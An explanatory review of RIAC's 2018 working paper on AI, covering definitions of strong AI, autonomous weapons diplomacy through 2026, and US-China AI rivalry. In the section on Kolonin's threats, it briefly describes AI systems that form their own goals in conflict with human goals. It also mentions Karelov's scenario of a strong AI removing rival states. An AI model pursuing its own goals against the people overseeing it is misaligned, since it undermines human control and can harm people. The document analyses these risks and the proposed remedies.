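# The Russian International Affairs Council's 2018 Working Paper on the International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence

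## What is the paper, and whose view does it give?

In late 2018 the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, published five essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect war, work, the law and relations between states. Together they form No. 44 in RIAC's working paper series. The Russian edition, Карелов, Карлюк and colleagues (2018), *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта*, has 60 pages, and RIAC printed 350 copies. (The surnames are Karelov and Karliuk.) RIAC presented the paper at a conference in Moscow on 6 November 2018. Its page for the English edition, Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues (2018), *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, is dated 18 December.

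### The publisher

RIAC owes its existence to the Russian state. According to RIAC's *General Information*, the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs and the news agency Interfax founded it under presidential decree No. 59-rp of 2 February 2010, when Dmitry Medvedev was president. The Council began its work with a general assembly in the Foreign Ministry's reception house, according to a RIAC news item, *Russian International Affairs Council set to work*. *Development of Public Diplomacy in Russia* (Ćwiek-Karpowicz 2010), written for a Polish institute, reported that most of the money was to come from the federal budget and that the Foreign Ministry was to draw up the charter and name the governing bodies. These arrangements may have changed by 2018.

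On its English site, RIAC calls itself "a link between the state, scholarly community, business, and civil society" and speaks of peace and friendship between peoples. In a more practical self-description at the back of the Russian edition, RIAC says it will produce recommendations for the Russian organisations, ministries and agencies that deal with foreign policy, and present the Russian vision of global problems to foreign audiences.

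The paper's editor-in-chief was Igor Ivanov, RIAC's president. He was Russia's foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then, until 2007, secretary of Russia's Security Council, which advises the president on defence and security.

The Russian government was already interested in AI by 2018. On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took the quotation from the state-funded broadcaster RT. Putin also warned against any one country having a monopoly on AI and offered to share Russian know-how, according to Associated Press (2017), in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler...'*.

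### The authors and their essays

The posts in the table are the ones Karelov and colleagues list at the back of the Russian edition. The essay titles are translated from the Russian, and the last column is a rough count.

| Author | Post in 2018 | Essay | Pages | Footnotes | Of these, to Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Scheftelowitsch | Researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, specialist in autonomous decision-making systems | Artificial Intelligence: The Time of the Weak | 9 | 35 | 2 |
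| Anton Kolonin | Lecturer at Novosibirsk State University, founder of Aigents, architect of SingularityNET | Artificial Intelligence: A Blessing or a Threat to Humanity? | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Sergey Karelov | Founder and chief technology officer of the company Witology, chairman of the League of Independent IT Experts | AI Nationalism and AI Nationalisation | 20 | 64 | 2 |
| Nikolay Markotkin | RIAC's programme manager for relations with the media and government, doctoral student in sociology | Brave New World without Work | 7 | 40 | 7 |
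| Maksim Karliuk | Research fellow at the HSE–Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development | Ethical and Legal Questions of Artificial Intelligence | 7 | 24 | 5 |

Scheftelowitsch opens with a survey of what AI programs could and could not yet do, and of the myths about them. Kolonin describes the obstacles to more general systems and the threats they pose, and calls for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Karelov, whose essay fills 20 of the 50 essay pages, argues that states have begun to put their own economic and military interests in AI ahead of cooperation and to pool resources with private companies. Markotkin asks which jobs automation will destroy and what governments can do about it. Karliuk, the group's lawyer, asks who should be held responsible for the harm when a machine acts in a way its makers could not foresee.

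Each essay has a single author, and the essays date from different months. Scheftelowitsch describes the field at the start of 2018, while Karelov surveys government documents up to the end of August and cites a magazine issue from September. Markotkin already refers to Scheftelowitsch's piece as an article on RIAC's website. The booklet is closer to an anthology than to a joint study, and its contributors do not try to reconcile their positions.

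RIAC also published some of the essays in English on its site. Karelov's appears there as *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, in a translation that is free in places. It changes "Big War", which Karelov gives as one way an AI arms race could end, to "World War III". It also omits a joke that likens strong AI to a forester who throws both quarrelling parties out of the wood.

### Weak and strong AI

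According to the paper's unsigned introduction, there is great confusion over terms in the field, and the paper is meant to put existing knowledge in order. The essays do this only partly. Scheftelowitsch starts from a dictionary definition of AI as the field that develops technologies for making computers act in ways that resemble intelligent behaviour. He points out that this leaves the meaning of "intelligence" to philosophers, and he sees no way to make the definition more exact while so little is known about the brain.

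Scheftelowitsch then divides AI into weak and strong. Weak AI is an algorithm that can solve narrowly specialised problems, such as playing chess. Strong AI handles a wider range of tasks, and ideally it can do at least what an adult human can, such as draw logical conclusions and plan actions. He treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as another name for strong AI.

He adds that the border between problems for weak AI and problems for strong AI moves. At the beginning of 2016, he says, people thought a computer would need strong AI to play the board game Go. That March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a champion, and Go became a problem for weak AI. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its victory showed that the game had never required broad ability.

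Kolonin distinguishes weak AI from general AI by a system's ability to learn. In his essay, weak AI automates one particular task and cannot teach itself another unless a human reprograms it. He places every system that existed in 2018 in this class. General AI is adaptable enough that, once suitably trained, it can be used in the most varied kinds of work. Kolonin notes that "strong AI" often means the same thing.

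He describes two kinds of AI between weak and general AI. Autonomous AI works for long periods without an operator. His example is a solar-powered drone that flies from the Champs-Élysées to Red Square and picks its own route and landing places. Adaptive AI acquires knowledge its makers did not build in, as a Russian-speaking dialogue program would if it learned new languages by itself. The two kinds above general AI are human-level AI, which masters the same skills as a person in a comparable time, and superhuman AI, which can learn things no person could.

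The two sets of definitions differ slightly. A system that could do many kinds of work, but did some of it worse than an adult or took far longer to learn it, would count as general AI for Kolonin and would fall short of Scheftelowitsch's ideal of strong AI. The introduction gives another definition, in which strong AI can make conscious management decisions on its own. Neither Kolonin nor Scheftelowitsch makes consciousness part of the definition, though Kolonin lists it among the problems researchers still have to solve. Judging whether strong AI has since arrived requires first choosing one of these definitions.

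### How far it is an establishment view

The publisher, the editor and RIAC's ties to serving ministers are all reasons to think the collection may give the view of the Russian establishment, the circle of ministries, former ministers and state institutions that makes foreign policy. When RIAC marked its tenth anniversary in 2021, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov sent greetings as chairman of its Board of Trustees, and Defence Minister Sergey Shoigu praised its work to "promote Russia's interests internationally". Lavrov's seat on the board is a formal tie, so it is stronger evidence than the ministers' praise, which is usual on anniversaries and came three years after the paper.

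The launch conference on 6 November drew an establishment audience, but that does not make the essays official. According to RIAC, military officers and government figures attended alongside AI specialists, business people and journalists. The three opening speakers were Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a General of the Army and ambassador who by then sat on the board of an academic institute; Andrey Kolosovsky, who also held an ambassador's rank but was there as a director of Microsoft Russia; and Andrei Sobolevski, who ran an institute of the Academy of Sciences. The programme covered the Russian, Chinese and American strategies for AI, autonomous weapons, cyber security, the labour market and legal regulation.

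In a disclaimer on the paper's imprint page, RIAC states that the opinions are solely the personal views and research positions of Карелов and colleagues and may differ from its own. Think tanks routinely print such notices, so the disclaimer would prove little by itself.

None of the five authors was a diplomat, military officer or government official, judging by the posts they list. Scheftelowitsch worked at a German university. Karelov mentions that he was once a colleague of the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee at Silicon Graphics, an American computer maker. Kolonin's remedies for the dangers of AI include Aigents and SingularityNET, the two projects he worked on, so he had an interest in promoting them.

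Unlike the other contributors, Markotkin was on RIAC's staff, where he handled relations with government. He is also listed as one of the paper's seven production editors. Even so, he criticizes Russia in his essay, calling its industry backward and saying its engineering schools are in decline. Most of the others also had some connection to the Council, as the English page labels all of them except Karliuk "RIAC Expert".

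Of the paper's 177 footnotes, about 145 cite Western sources, and nearly 90 of those are American. Only 19 cite Russian sources and 7 cite Asian ones. Sorting them takes some judgement (two of Karliuk's five "Russian" notes cite Russian translations of a South Korean law and a resolution of the European Parliament), but Western sources would be a large majority under any reasonable count.

Karelov's essay is the most striking case because it is the one about rivalry between states. Only two of his 64 notes cite Russian works, and one of those is his own article. Ten cite material from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on China, and two cite documents on the Chinese government's website. Much of what Karelov tells Russian readers about China's military plans therefore comes from what American analysts had told Congress.

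The essay relies heavily on American sources, so it is poor evidence of what Russian officials knew or believed about the AI race. It can still express a Russian view, since an analyst in Moscow can read a report to Congress and draw conclusions that suit Russia.

The introduction, less than two pages long, is the closest the paper comes to a statement by RIAC itself. Its writer dismisses the popular fear of an AI apocalypse as groundless, but sees a real danger of a new arms race while the great powers distrust one another. The writer notes that treaties govern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law (translated from the Russian). The writer also thinks states are too tempted by the prospect of a better weapon to seriously consider humanitarian concerns. This view is in tension with Kolonin's call for a ban a few pages later.

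RIAC's standing suggests that it hoped to reach people in and around the ministries, but is a poor guide to the paper's content. The opinions belong to five individuals, most of them technical people outside government, and nothing in the booklet suggests that a ministry commissioned or approved them.

### Who has cited it

There is little evidence that others have used the paper. Searches for its English and Russian titles found no outside work that cites it, but neither search covered a citation index, so some citations may exist. RIAC's page for the English edition shows ratings from three readers and an unlabelled number, 37767, which may be a count of visits.

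## What did the authors think AI could do, and which dangers did they see?

Two of the five essays, Scheftelowitsch's and Kolonin's, are about AI itself. The two men differed on what would follow the weak AI of 2018. Scheftelowitsch refused to predict when strong AI would arrive, while Kolonin was sure that somebody would eventually build it.

### Where the progress came from

In the collection by Карелов and colleagues, Scheftelowitsch attributes the progress since the mid-2000s to faster computers and better data. In 2001 a top-end Pentium III processor could do 1.4 billion arithmetic operations a second. Ten years later a Core i5 could do 120 billion, an increase he rounds up to almost a hundredfold. Demand for realistic video games had also made graphics cards powerful processors, and one 2011 card peaked at 675 billion operations a second. Over the same years people digitised and hand-sorted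 texts, photographs and sound recordings, which gave programs large sets of labelled examples to learn from.

Faster computers made neural networks practical, though the idea dates from the 1940s. These programs consist of many simple connected units that adjust their connections during training. Scheftelowitsch explains that a deep network first detects local details of a picture, such as a difference in colour between neighbouring pixels, and then larger features such as lines and shapes. Larger networks can solve harder problems.

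This account has held up well. The language models of 2026 also depend on computing power and data, although most of their training text is unlabeled because they learn by predicting the next word. Scheftelowitsch overstates one success, however. He says other groups had done as well at the video game StarCraft II as Google's engineers had at Go, but the 2017 paper he cites calls the game "a new challenge", and the programs it tested made little progress in full matches. A program reached the level of the best players only in 2019.

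### What Scheftelowitsch considered unsolved

Scheftelowitsch argues that some tasks, such as writing a novel or choosing the most beautiful photograph, are hard for a computer because nobody can state them exactly. Others are hard even when stated exactly. He writes that no algorithm for proving mathematical statements is much better than trying every possible chain of logical steps. A robot that plays football has to deal with a huge number of variables and imprecise observations. Computers were also far weaker than the brain, which he says has 100 billion neurons. The largest simulation he knew of, from 2013, covered 1.7 billion neurons and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

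He describes two further weaknesses of machine learning. A program that knows only the classes "cherry" and "pear" has no good way to recognise an apple as something new. Programs are also oversensitive. A person can fool face recognition with a harmless-looking pair of glasses, and a change to a photograph that no human would notice can make a program mistake a panda for an ape.

His list has aged most on mathematical proof. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture, open since 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, the proof uses a completely new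 construction. Nobody could find such a proof by trying every chain of steps, because the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. Scheftelowitsch's sentence may still be true of the worst case, since there may be no fast method that works for every provable statement, but it was a poor guide to the problems mathematicians care about.

Programs can now also write a novel, if it only has to be long and coherent. They learned from existing books and from people's ratings of their output, so nobody had to define a novel first. The problem of unknown classes is partly solved. A model trained on pictures and text can describe an object without a ready-made label for it, but its training data usually included apples, so this is an easier test than the one Scheftelowitsch set. Adversarial images remain a problem, because attackers have got past most of the many defences researchers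 have proposed.

AI has progressed more slowly at physical tasks than at proofs. Scheftelowitsch reports that in 2017 BMW promised to have a car by 2021 that could take passengers to their destination without a driver's help. BMW missed that date. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but only in selected areas. This fits what he calls Moravec's paradox: abilities that took millions of years to evolve seem effortless to people but are hard for machines, while chess and calculation are hard for people but easy for machines.

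People can discount each of these successes afterwards, as they did with Go, but doing so is less justified for a language model that translates, writes programs and answers questions about photographs than it was for AlphaGo.

Scheftelowitsch gives no date for strong AI. He rejects both the forecast that it will come next year and the claim that it is impossible in principle. He says it depends on solving several engineering and mathematical problems of unknown difficulty, and notes that Fermat's Last Theorem took some 350 years to prove. The example supports his caution about dates, but it doesn't show that strong AI is far off.

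### Kolonin's obstacles

Kolonin's essay, which RIAC published in English as *Artificial Intelligence: A Blessing or a Threat for Humanity?*, lists seven problems that, according to most experts, researchers had to solve before they could build general AI. The last column of the table is a judgement, and some entries are open to dispute.

| Obstacle | What Kolonin wanted | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
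| Few-shot learning | Learning from a small amount of material | Largely solved in use, not in training |
| Strong generalisation | Recognising things in conditions unlike those of the training material | Much better, still uneven |
| Generative models | Learning how an object is formed, not just its features | Programs generate text and images well; how deeply they grasp them is disputed |
| Structured learning | Representing things as layered hierarchies of parts | Mostly bypassed |
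| Catastrophic forgetting | Learning a new class of objects without losing the old ones | Worked around |
| Incremental learning | Building up knowledge steadily, as a baby does with language | Worked around |
| Consciousness | An inner picture of the world in which to try out actions safely | Models can plan; no agreed account of consciousness |

Kolonin contrasted few-shot learning with deep learning, which needed masses of specially prepared material, but he did not expect few-shot learning to come about as it did. Language models can learn a new task from two or three examples in a prompt, but only after training on far more text than any system of 2018. His complaint about deep learning's need for data still applies to how developers make a model, though no longer to how people use it.

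Forgetting is harder to solve. Developers usually train a model on a mix of material, leave it largely fixed, and then supply anything new as text. This is useful, but it falls short of Kolonin's ideal, in which a system's command of language grows gradually from a baby's to an adult's.

Despite these problems, Kolonin does not doubt that strong AI will be built. He argues that engineers can build it without understanding the brain, just as they built rockets without understanding how birds fly. Following the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, he sees strong AI as the next step in an evolution that led from atoms to cells, nervous systems and writing. He expects it to rescue humanity in the very long run, because only non-biological forms could outlive the Solar System. He reports expert estimates of when strong AI will arrive, ranging from about ten years to several decades. His evolutionary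 argument doesn't show which estimate is right, and it depends on the assumption that a trend towards complexity must continue.

### Six threats

Kolonin says the six threats he describes require only autonomous or adaptive systems, not strong AI, and are already relevant. Three concern weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons could be as simple as assassination drones, 3D-printed in bulk or in a home workshop. A hostile state could acquire weapons that react faster and predict better than those of its neighbours, and states could then enter a new arms race. Another threat is that a minority could come to control production and shut most people out of it.

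Another threat comes from worldwide networks that process data, spread information and make decisions with less and less human involvement. They could act so fast, and on such a scale, that nobody could predict their social effects from experience. Kolonin's example is China's social credit system, a set of schemes that rate how trustworthy people and companies are. He calls it "a unique experiment of truly civilizational scale".

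The remaining threat, fourth on his list, is a system that sets its own goals, some of which conflict with human goals. Industrial and household systems could do this as well as weapons, if they were autonomous and adaptable enough. Such a system would be better able than people to achieve its goals because it would work faster, handle more information and predict more accurately. Kolonin regrets that the scale of this threat in particular is poorly understood, by "the community" (apparently researchers) in the Russian text and by humanity as a whole in the English version.

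Scheftelowitsch discusses a related danger more briefly and with less alarm. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), he says scientists worry most that people will give a strong AI large resources and a goal that ignores human interests. People would make this mistake before the system starts work, so more careful design might prevent it. In Kolonin's version, the goal may appear while the system is running, and somebody would then have to find out what it is.

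Kolonin speaks of conscious goal-setting, yet he lists consciousness among the unsolved problems and does not explain how a household machine would come to form goals. But the danger does not require consciousness, because a system that chooses its own intermediate steps towards an assigned task can choose harmful ones.

### Four remedies

Kolonin's first remedy is an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with international measures to enforce it.

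His second proposal is state support for research, above all on explainable AI, which tries to show why a program reached a decision. With deep neural networks, he says, nobody could check a decision before the machine carried it out, or analyse it afterwards. He also wants researchers to study how goals form, so that people can program machines with values instead of rules and control their goals instead of their actions. Of his remedies, this most directly addresses machines with goals of their own. A list of forbidden actions will always miss some, and a system with acceptable goals would have no reason to look for the ones left out. But inspectors can observe a machine's actions and have to infer its goals, so the proposal depends on explainable AI, which did not yet exist.

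Kolonin's other two remedies are about openness. He wants wider access to AI through mass teaching, funded by the profits of automation, and open-source programs. He also wants states to agree rules on the openness of algorithms, with independent audits by international bodies, national agencies and private individuals. His examples are his own projects, Aigents for open access and SingularityNET for openness in algorithms. The byline of the English version lists his posts at both, but he does not mention the connection in the text.

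Open code would make audits easier, but it would also give better software to anyone building a home-made assassination drone. Kolonin does not discuss this conflict between his remedies.

### Could a ban on autonomous weapons work?

Scheftelowitsch also sees reasons to limit autonomous weapons but does not call for a ban. He thinks reducing the case for control to ethics is too simple, and he bases his own largely on strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. Autonomous systems could escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control. The technology would also spread in ways governments could not monitor. He says that the export of a cruise missile is easy to see and physics limits its range, but no comparable check exists for program code. The same algorithms have civilian uses, and scientists, who depend on international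 cooperation, would resist limits on research or publication.

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist who wrote about these weapons for RIAC's site in 2018, describes how escalation might happen. People take too long to analyse a situation and decide what to do, so armed forces hand more of the work to machines. Eventually, a human may only have to press a button to approve a decision that a machine has already made. If both sides in a crisis worked like this, neither would have much time to discover that an alarm was false.

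Scheftelowitsch's point about code is a reason to want limits, but it also casts doubt on whether they would work. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for an operator's permission and one that does not may be a few lines of software, which its owner could change after an inspection. Kolonin asks for enforcement without saying how it would deal with this. A treaty between states would also be least effective against his simplest example, a drone built in a home workshop. It could still discourage open deployment and large orders from industry, so the difficulty of verification weakens the case for a ban without defeating it.

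Some weapons were already close to full autonomy. Scheftelowitsch notes that short-range air and missile defences leave the human out of the decision because people react too slowly, and that modern anti-ship missiles can divide targets among themselves. He writes that the UN talks had produced no mutual obligations by early 2018 because such systems already existed, autonomous weapons were hard to define, and states were reluctant to give up a promising technology. RIAC's introduction goes further, expressing doubt that states will seriously weigh humanitarian concerns at all.

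### Russia's position at the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also covers anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. Russia set out its view in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* in April 2018, some months before RIAC published Kolonin's call for a ban. It complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no such weapons were in operation and states had not agreed on a definition. It wanted the definition to exclude existing highly automated systems, and it opposed any discussion of drones under this heading. It accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide what form that control would take.

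The Russian government also argued that automation can protect civilians, because a guided weapon is less likely than an unguided one to hit them by accident. Neither Scheftelowitsch nor Kolonin answers this argument, which is probably the best one against a ban. However, the comparison does not fully support Russia's position, because a guided bomb shows only that machines can help to hit a target, which a human may still have chosen.

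The Russian government stated its position more explicitly in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It opposed both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, but conceded that limits on targets, duration and area of use could make the weapons more predictable.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia repeated that it "does not see any convincing reasons requiring immediate restrictions and bans" on autonomous weapons. It rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase used by supporters of new rules, as a political term with no general relation to law. It defined autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices, other than ordnance, that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia also recommended that an operator continuously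 monitor such weapons and be able to stop a mission. Read literally, the definition would exclude any weapon that followed this advice, and so would any rules based on the definition.

Russia held to this position in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October the newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* ("Russia did not support a ban on weapons with AI"), quoted Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, as saying that Russia did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" to achieve an immediate ban. He noted that Washington also rejected one. His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, was slightly less firm on 16 November. According to RT (2026), in *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* ("Russia's Foreign Ministry opposed new restrictions on autonomous weapons"), he said that "at the moment" Russia did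 not think it was time for further restrictions, and he hoped the expert group would receive a new mandate (both quotations translated from the Russian).

The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva that day. Kommersant, citing Reuters, reported that most of the 128 member states favoured talks on a binding document, while the United States wanted a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding one. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the majority.

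Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, states were to "elaborate" an instrument, and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on corridor conversations. Russia's objections are therefore less certain than the outcome, which other reports confirm.

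States have until 2028 to work out a text, and they left open whether it will be binding. *The Science Diplomat* (November 2026) ran the headline *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably. In the same report, activists said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

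## How did it expect AI to change relations between states?

In his contribution to the working paper, Karelov writes that until 2018, discussions of AI's dangers were mostly about job losses, legal problems, cyber security and a revolt of the machines. Then politicians and generals began to see AI as a source of national power. Karelov finds two trends in their plans, which he calls AI nationalism (a turn away from international cooperation) and AI nationalisation (the pooling of state and private resources for state goals). He expects these trends to lead to an arms race between the United States and China, with most other countries reduced to "AI colonies".

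### AI nationalism

Karelov's evidence is the national AI strategies published by the end of August 2018. More than 20 governments had set out some kind of plan by then, and the number of countries with a strategy had more than tripled in a year. Japan's strategy ran to 25 pages, while the House of Lords in Britain published 1,581 pages of written evidence alone. Karelov says both trends are clear in all the documents, but he names only five countries that had announced a course of AI nationalism: China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and France. The British example is weak because Britain opened a defence AI laboratory in the hope of joining American military programmes, which looks more like cooperation with an ally.

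The term comes from *AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay by the British investor Ian Hogarth. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would destabilise economies and armies and so force governments to act. He listed nine steps they could take, including funding research, blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies, and expected the more drastic ones to become more common. Hogarth also called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped it would give way to cooperation, with AI as a global public good, but Karelov doesn't mention that hope.

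One of Karelov's two reasons for the trend is that governments expect a great deal from AI. They think it could raise efficiency in almost every industry, as electricity did, and produce military breakthroughs comparable to stealth aircraft. Many officers take seriously the idea that AI could settle nuclear deterrence in their own side's favour by letting it strike faster. Karelov admits that these are only expectations, extrapolated from the recent pace of progress, but his argument still holds because governments' belief in AI's military value is enough to drive an arms race.

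The other reason is "technological entanglement", meaning that globalisation has involved rival states' companies, investors and researchers in the same technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an AI laboratory in China. Chinese investors owned large stakes in promising Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attended the best American universities. Karelov thinks this has almost eliminated technological sovereignty. He expects governments to try to restore it by restricting exports, patents, publications, takeovers, investment and the movement of talent.

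Karelov took the idea from *Technological entanglement*, a 2018 report by the analyst Elsa Kania, which describes the technological ties between the United States and China as real cooperation that continues despite their rivalry. Karelov calls these ties "a very unpleasant problem" and discusses them mainly as a way for American technology to leak to China.

### AI nationalisation and the forecast

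The model for AI nationalisation is China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which private companies and the state, including its armed forces, share goals and resources. Karelov claims that this policy let China nearly catch up with the United States in a few years, and that this left other countries no choice but to copy it.

He does not show that the policy was the cause. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders were building on state-led success in technologies such as 5G, and their national AI plan mobilised ministries, local governments and research institutes as well as private firms. They thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not foresee what generative models could do. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund. State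 support probably helped, but military-civil fusion was at most part of the reason.

Karelov predicts from the two trends that AI may stop globalisation and replace it with what RIAC's English version calls "global Balkanization". He thinks China's "authoritarian-democratic model" of relations between state and business will probably triumph everywhere. He also predicts that the arms race between the two leading countries will end in a great war or, less probably, in a strong AI that removes both rivals. He gives no dates and does not explain why war is more likely. He adds that both trends will at some point sustain themselves even if AI progresses slowly, which nobody has been able to test because AI has not progressed slowly.

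Countries outside the leading pair, from the poorest to France and Germany, face what he calls AI neocolonialism. He expects them to supply big data, the new gold and silver, and to have no more than a hope of the colonisers' goodwill and financial help. Hogarth had described something similar and explained the mechanism more clearly. He quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that most countries would be unable to tax the big AI companies and would come to depend on welfare payments from the United States or China. Hogarth compared this to "a new kind of colonialism". As an example of the trade in data, he cited Zimbabwe's agreement in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese company CloudWalk in return for face-recognition technology.

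### Was China level with the United States?

Karelov's sources disagreed about how close the two leading countries were. Jeffrey Ding, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), estimated each country's share of the world's AI resources under four headings, which he called drivers, and averaged the results. A score of 100 would mean that one country controlled all AI technology.

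| Driver | What Ding measured, as a share of the world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile-phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |

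China's score is (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17, and the American score is (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33.

China leads only on data, the least reliable of the figures. Ding wanted each country's share of the world's data but could not find an American figure to compare with the Chinese one, so he counted mobile-phone users instead. This favours the country with more people and ignores the data that American companies such as Google and Facebook collect from users abroad. Without the data row, the averages would be 16 for China and 42 for the United States, and China would drop from about half the American score to less than two fifths.

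The scores also depend on weighting the four drivers equally, which Ding presented as a first attempt that readers could adjust if they thought one driver more important. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries' scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, where 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of their other three scores. This gives *w* ≈ 5.2, so data would have to count for more than hardware, research and the commercial sector combined. Ding says "over four times", a looser figure from the same calculation. Doubling the weight of hardware instead would widen the gap to 15 against 35.

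Karelov reproduces the index, with a translation error that turns presentations at the conference into conferences held, but he prefers the view of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In the chapter *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* of its 2017 report, the commission found China "now on par with the United States in artificial intelligence". It ranked nine dual-use technologies and judged the two countries roughly equal in AI, quantum information and high-performance computing.

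Karelov's reason is that Ding studied civilian AI, while the commission's experts also considered weapons. He mentions China's priority for unmanned systems, its plan to leapfrog the American military with "intelligent" weapons, and its interest in *shashoujian*, or "trump card" weapons, which strike a stronger enemy where it is most vulnerable. One example is a swarm of small drones that disables an aircraft carrier.

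This is a poor reason to prefer the commission's ranking. The note under its table, which Karelov also reproduces, lists the criteria as number of companies, market share, research funding, patents, publications and citations, which are also civilian measures. The military factors he adds are mostly plans, which show only what China wanted to have. The ranking was also older than Ding's report, since it was based on a March 2017 hearing. Ding's estimate had better support than the commission's finding of parity.

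### Google and the Pentagon

Karelov expects technology companies to resist AI nationalisation and governments to overcome their resistance. His main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reported that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement in April 2018, and that a dozen resignations followed. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

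Karelov then describes how Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, replied within days that the ethical choice for Google's engineers was to work on some national-security projects. Karelov says the rest of the industry came to Google's aid. In July Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and others pledged not to build lethal autonomous weapons, and in August 116 AI figures asked the UN to ban them. Sandro Gaycken, an adviser to NATO, answered that the CIA should force the "naive hippy developers" of Silicon Valley to understand the threat.

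The July pledge does date from 2018, but the Future of Life Institute (2017) published the announcement of the letter on 20 August 2017, and Karelov's footnotes also date it to 2017. The 116 signatories, all founders of robotics and AI companies, could not have been defending Google's withdrawal from Maven, because Google did not sign the contract until September 2017. RIAC's English version repeats the mistake. The general point holds without the letter, but the industry's resistance in the summer of 2018 was smaller than Karelov suggests.

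That resistance did not last. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise, made days after the Maven decision, not to develop AI for weapons. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies wanted this business. Karelov had wondered whether the United States might adopt something like Stalin's *sharashki*, prison laboratories where scientists worked on whatever the state ordered, but it has not.

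### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Karelov was right that governments would restrict trade in AI technology. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules over the next two years. American limits on investment in Chinese AI took effect in January 2025. In December 2025 President Donald Trump partly loosened the chip rules by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. GIGA, a German research institute, observes that states and companies now put narrow interests ahead of public safety. But Karelov was largely wrong about open research. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of their strongest models for anyone to download.

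AI nationalisation has also advanced in the United States, more through control than ownership. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. Yet that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

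This is still some way from China's system. According to American Affairs, the Chinese state subsidises infrastructure and regulates algorithms, while the American state hesitates to regulate models but puts many regulatory barriers in the way of building. The interventions of June 2026 make this contrast less clear but don't remove it. Washington also remains in conflict with its largest technology companies. Hogarth predicted that it would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it needed the companies against China, but it sued both and won a case against Google in 2024.

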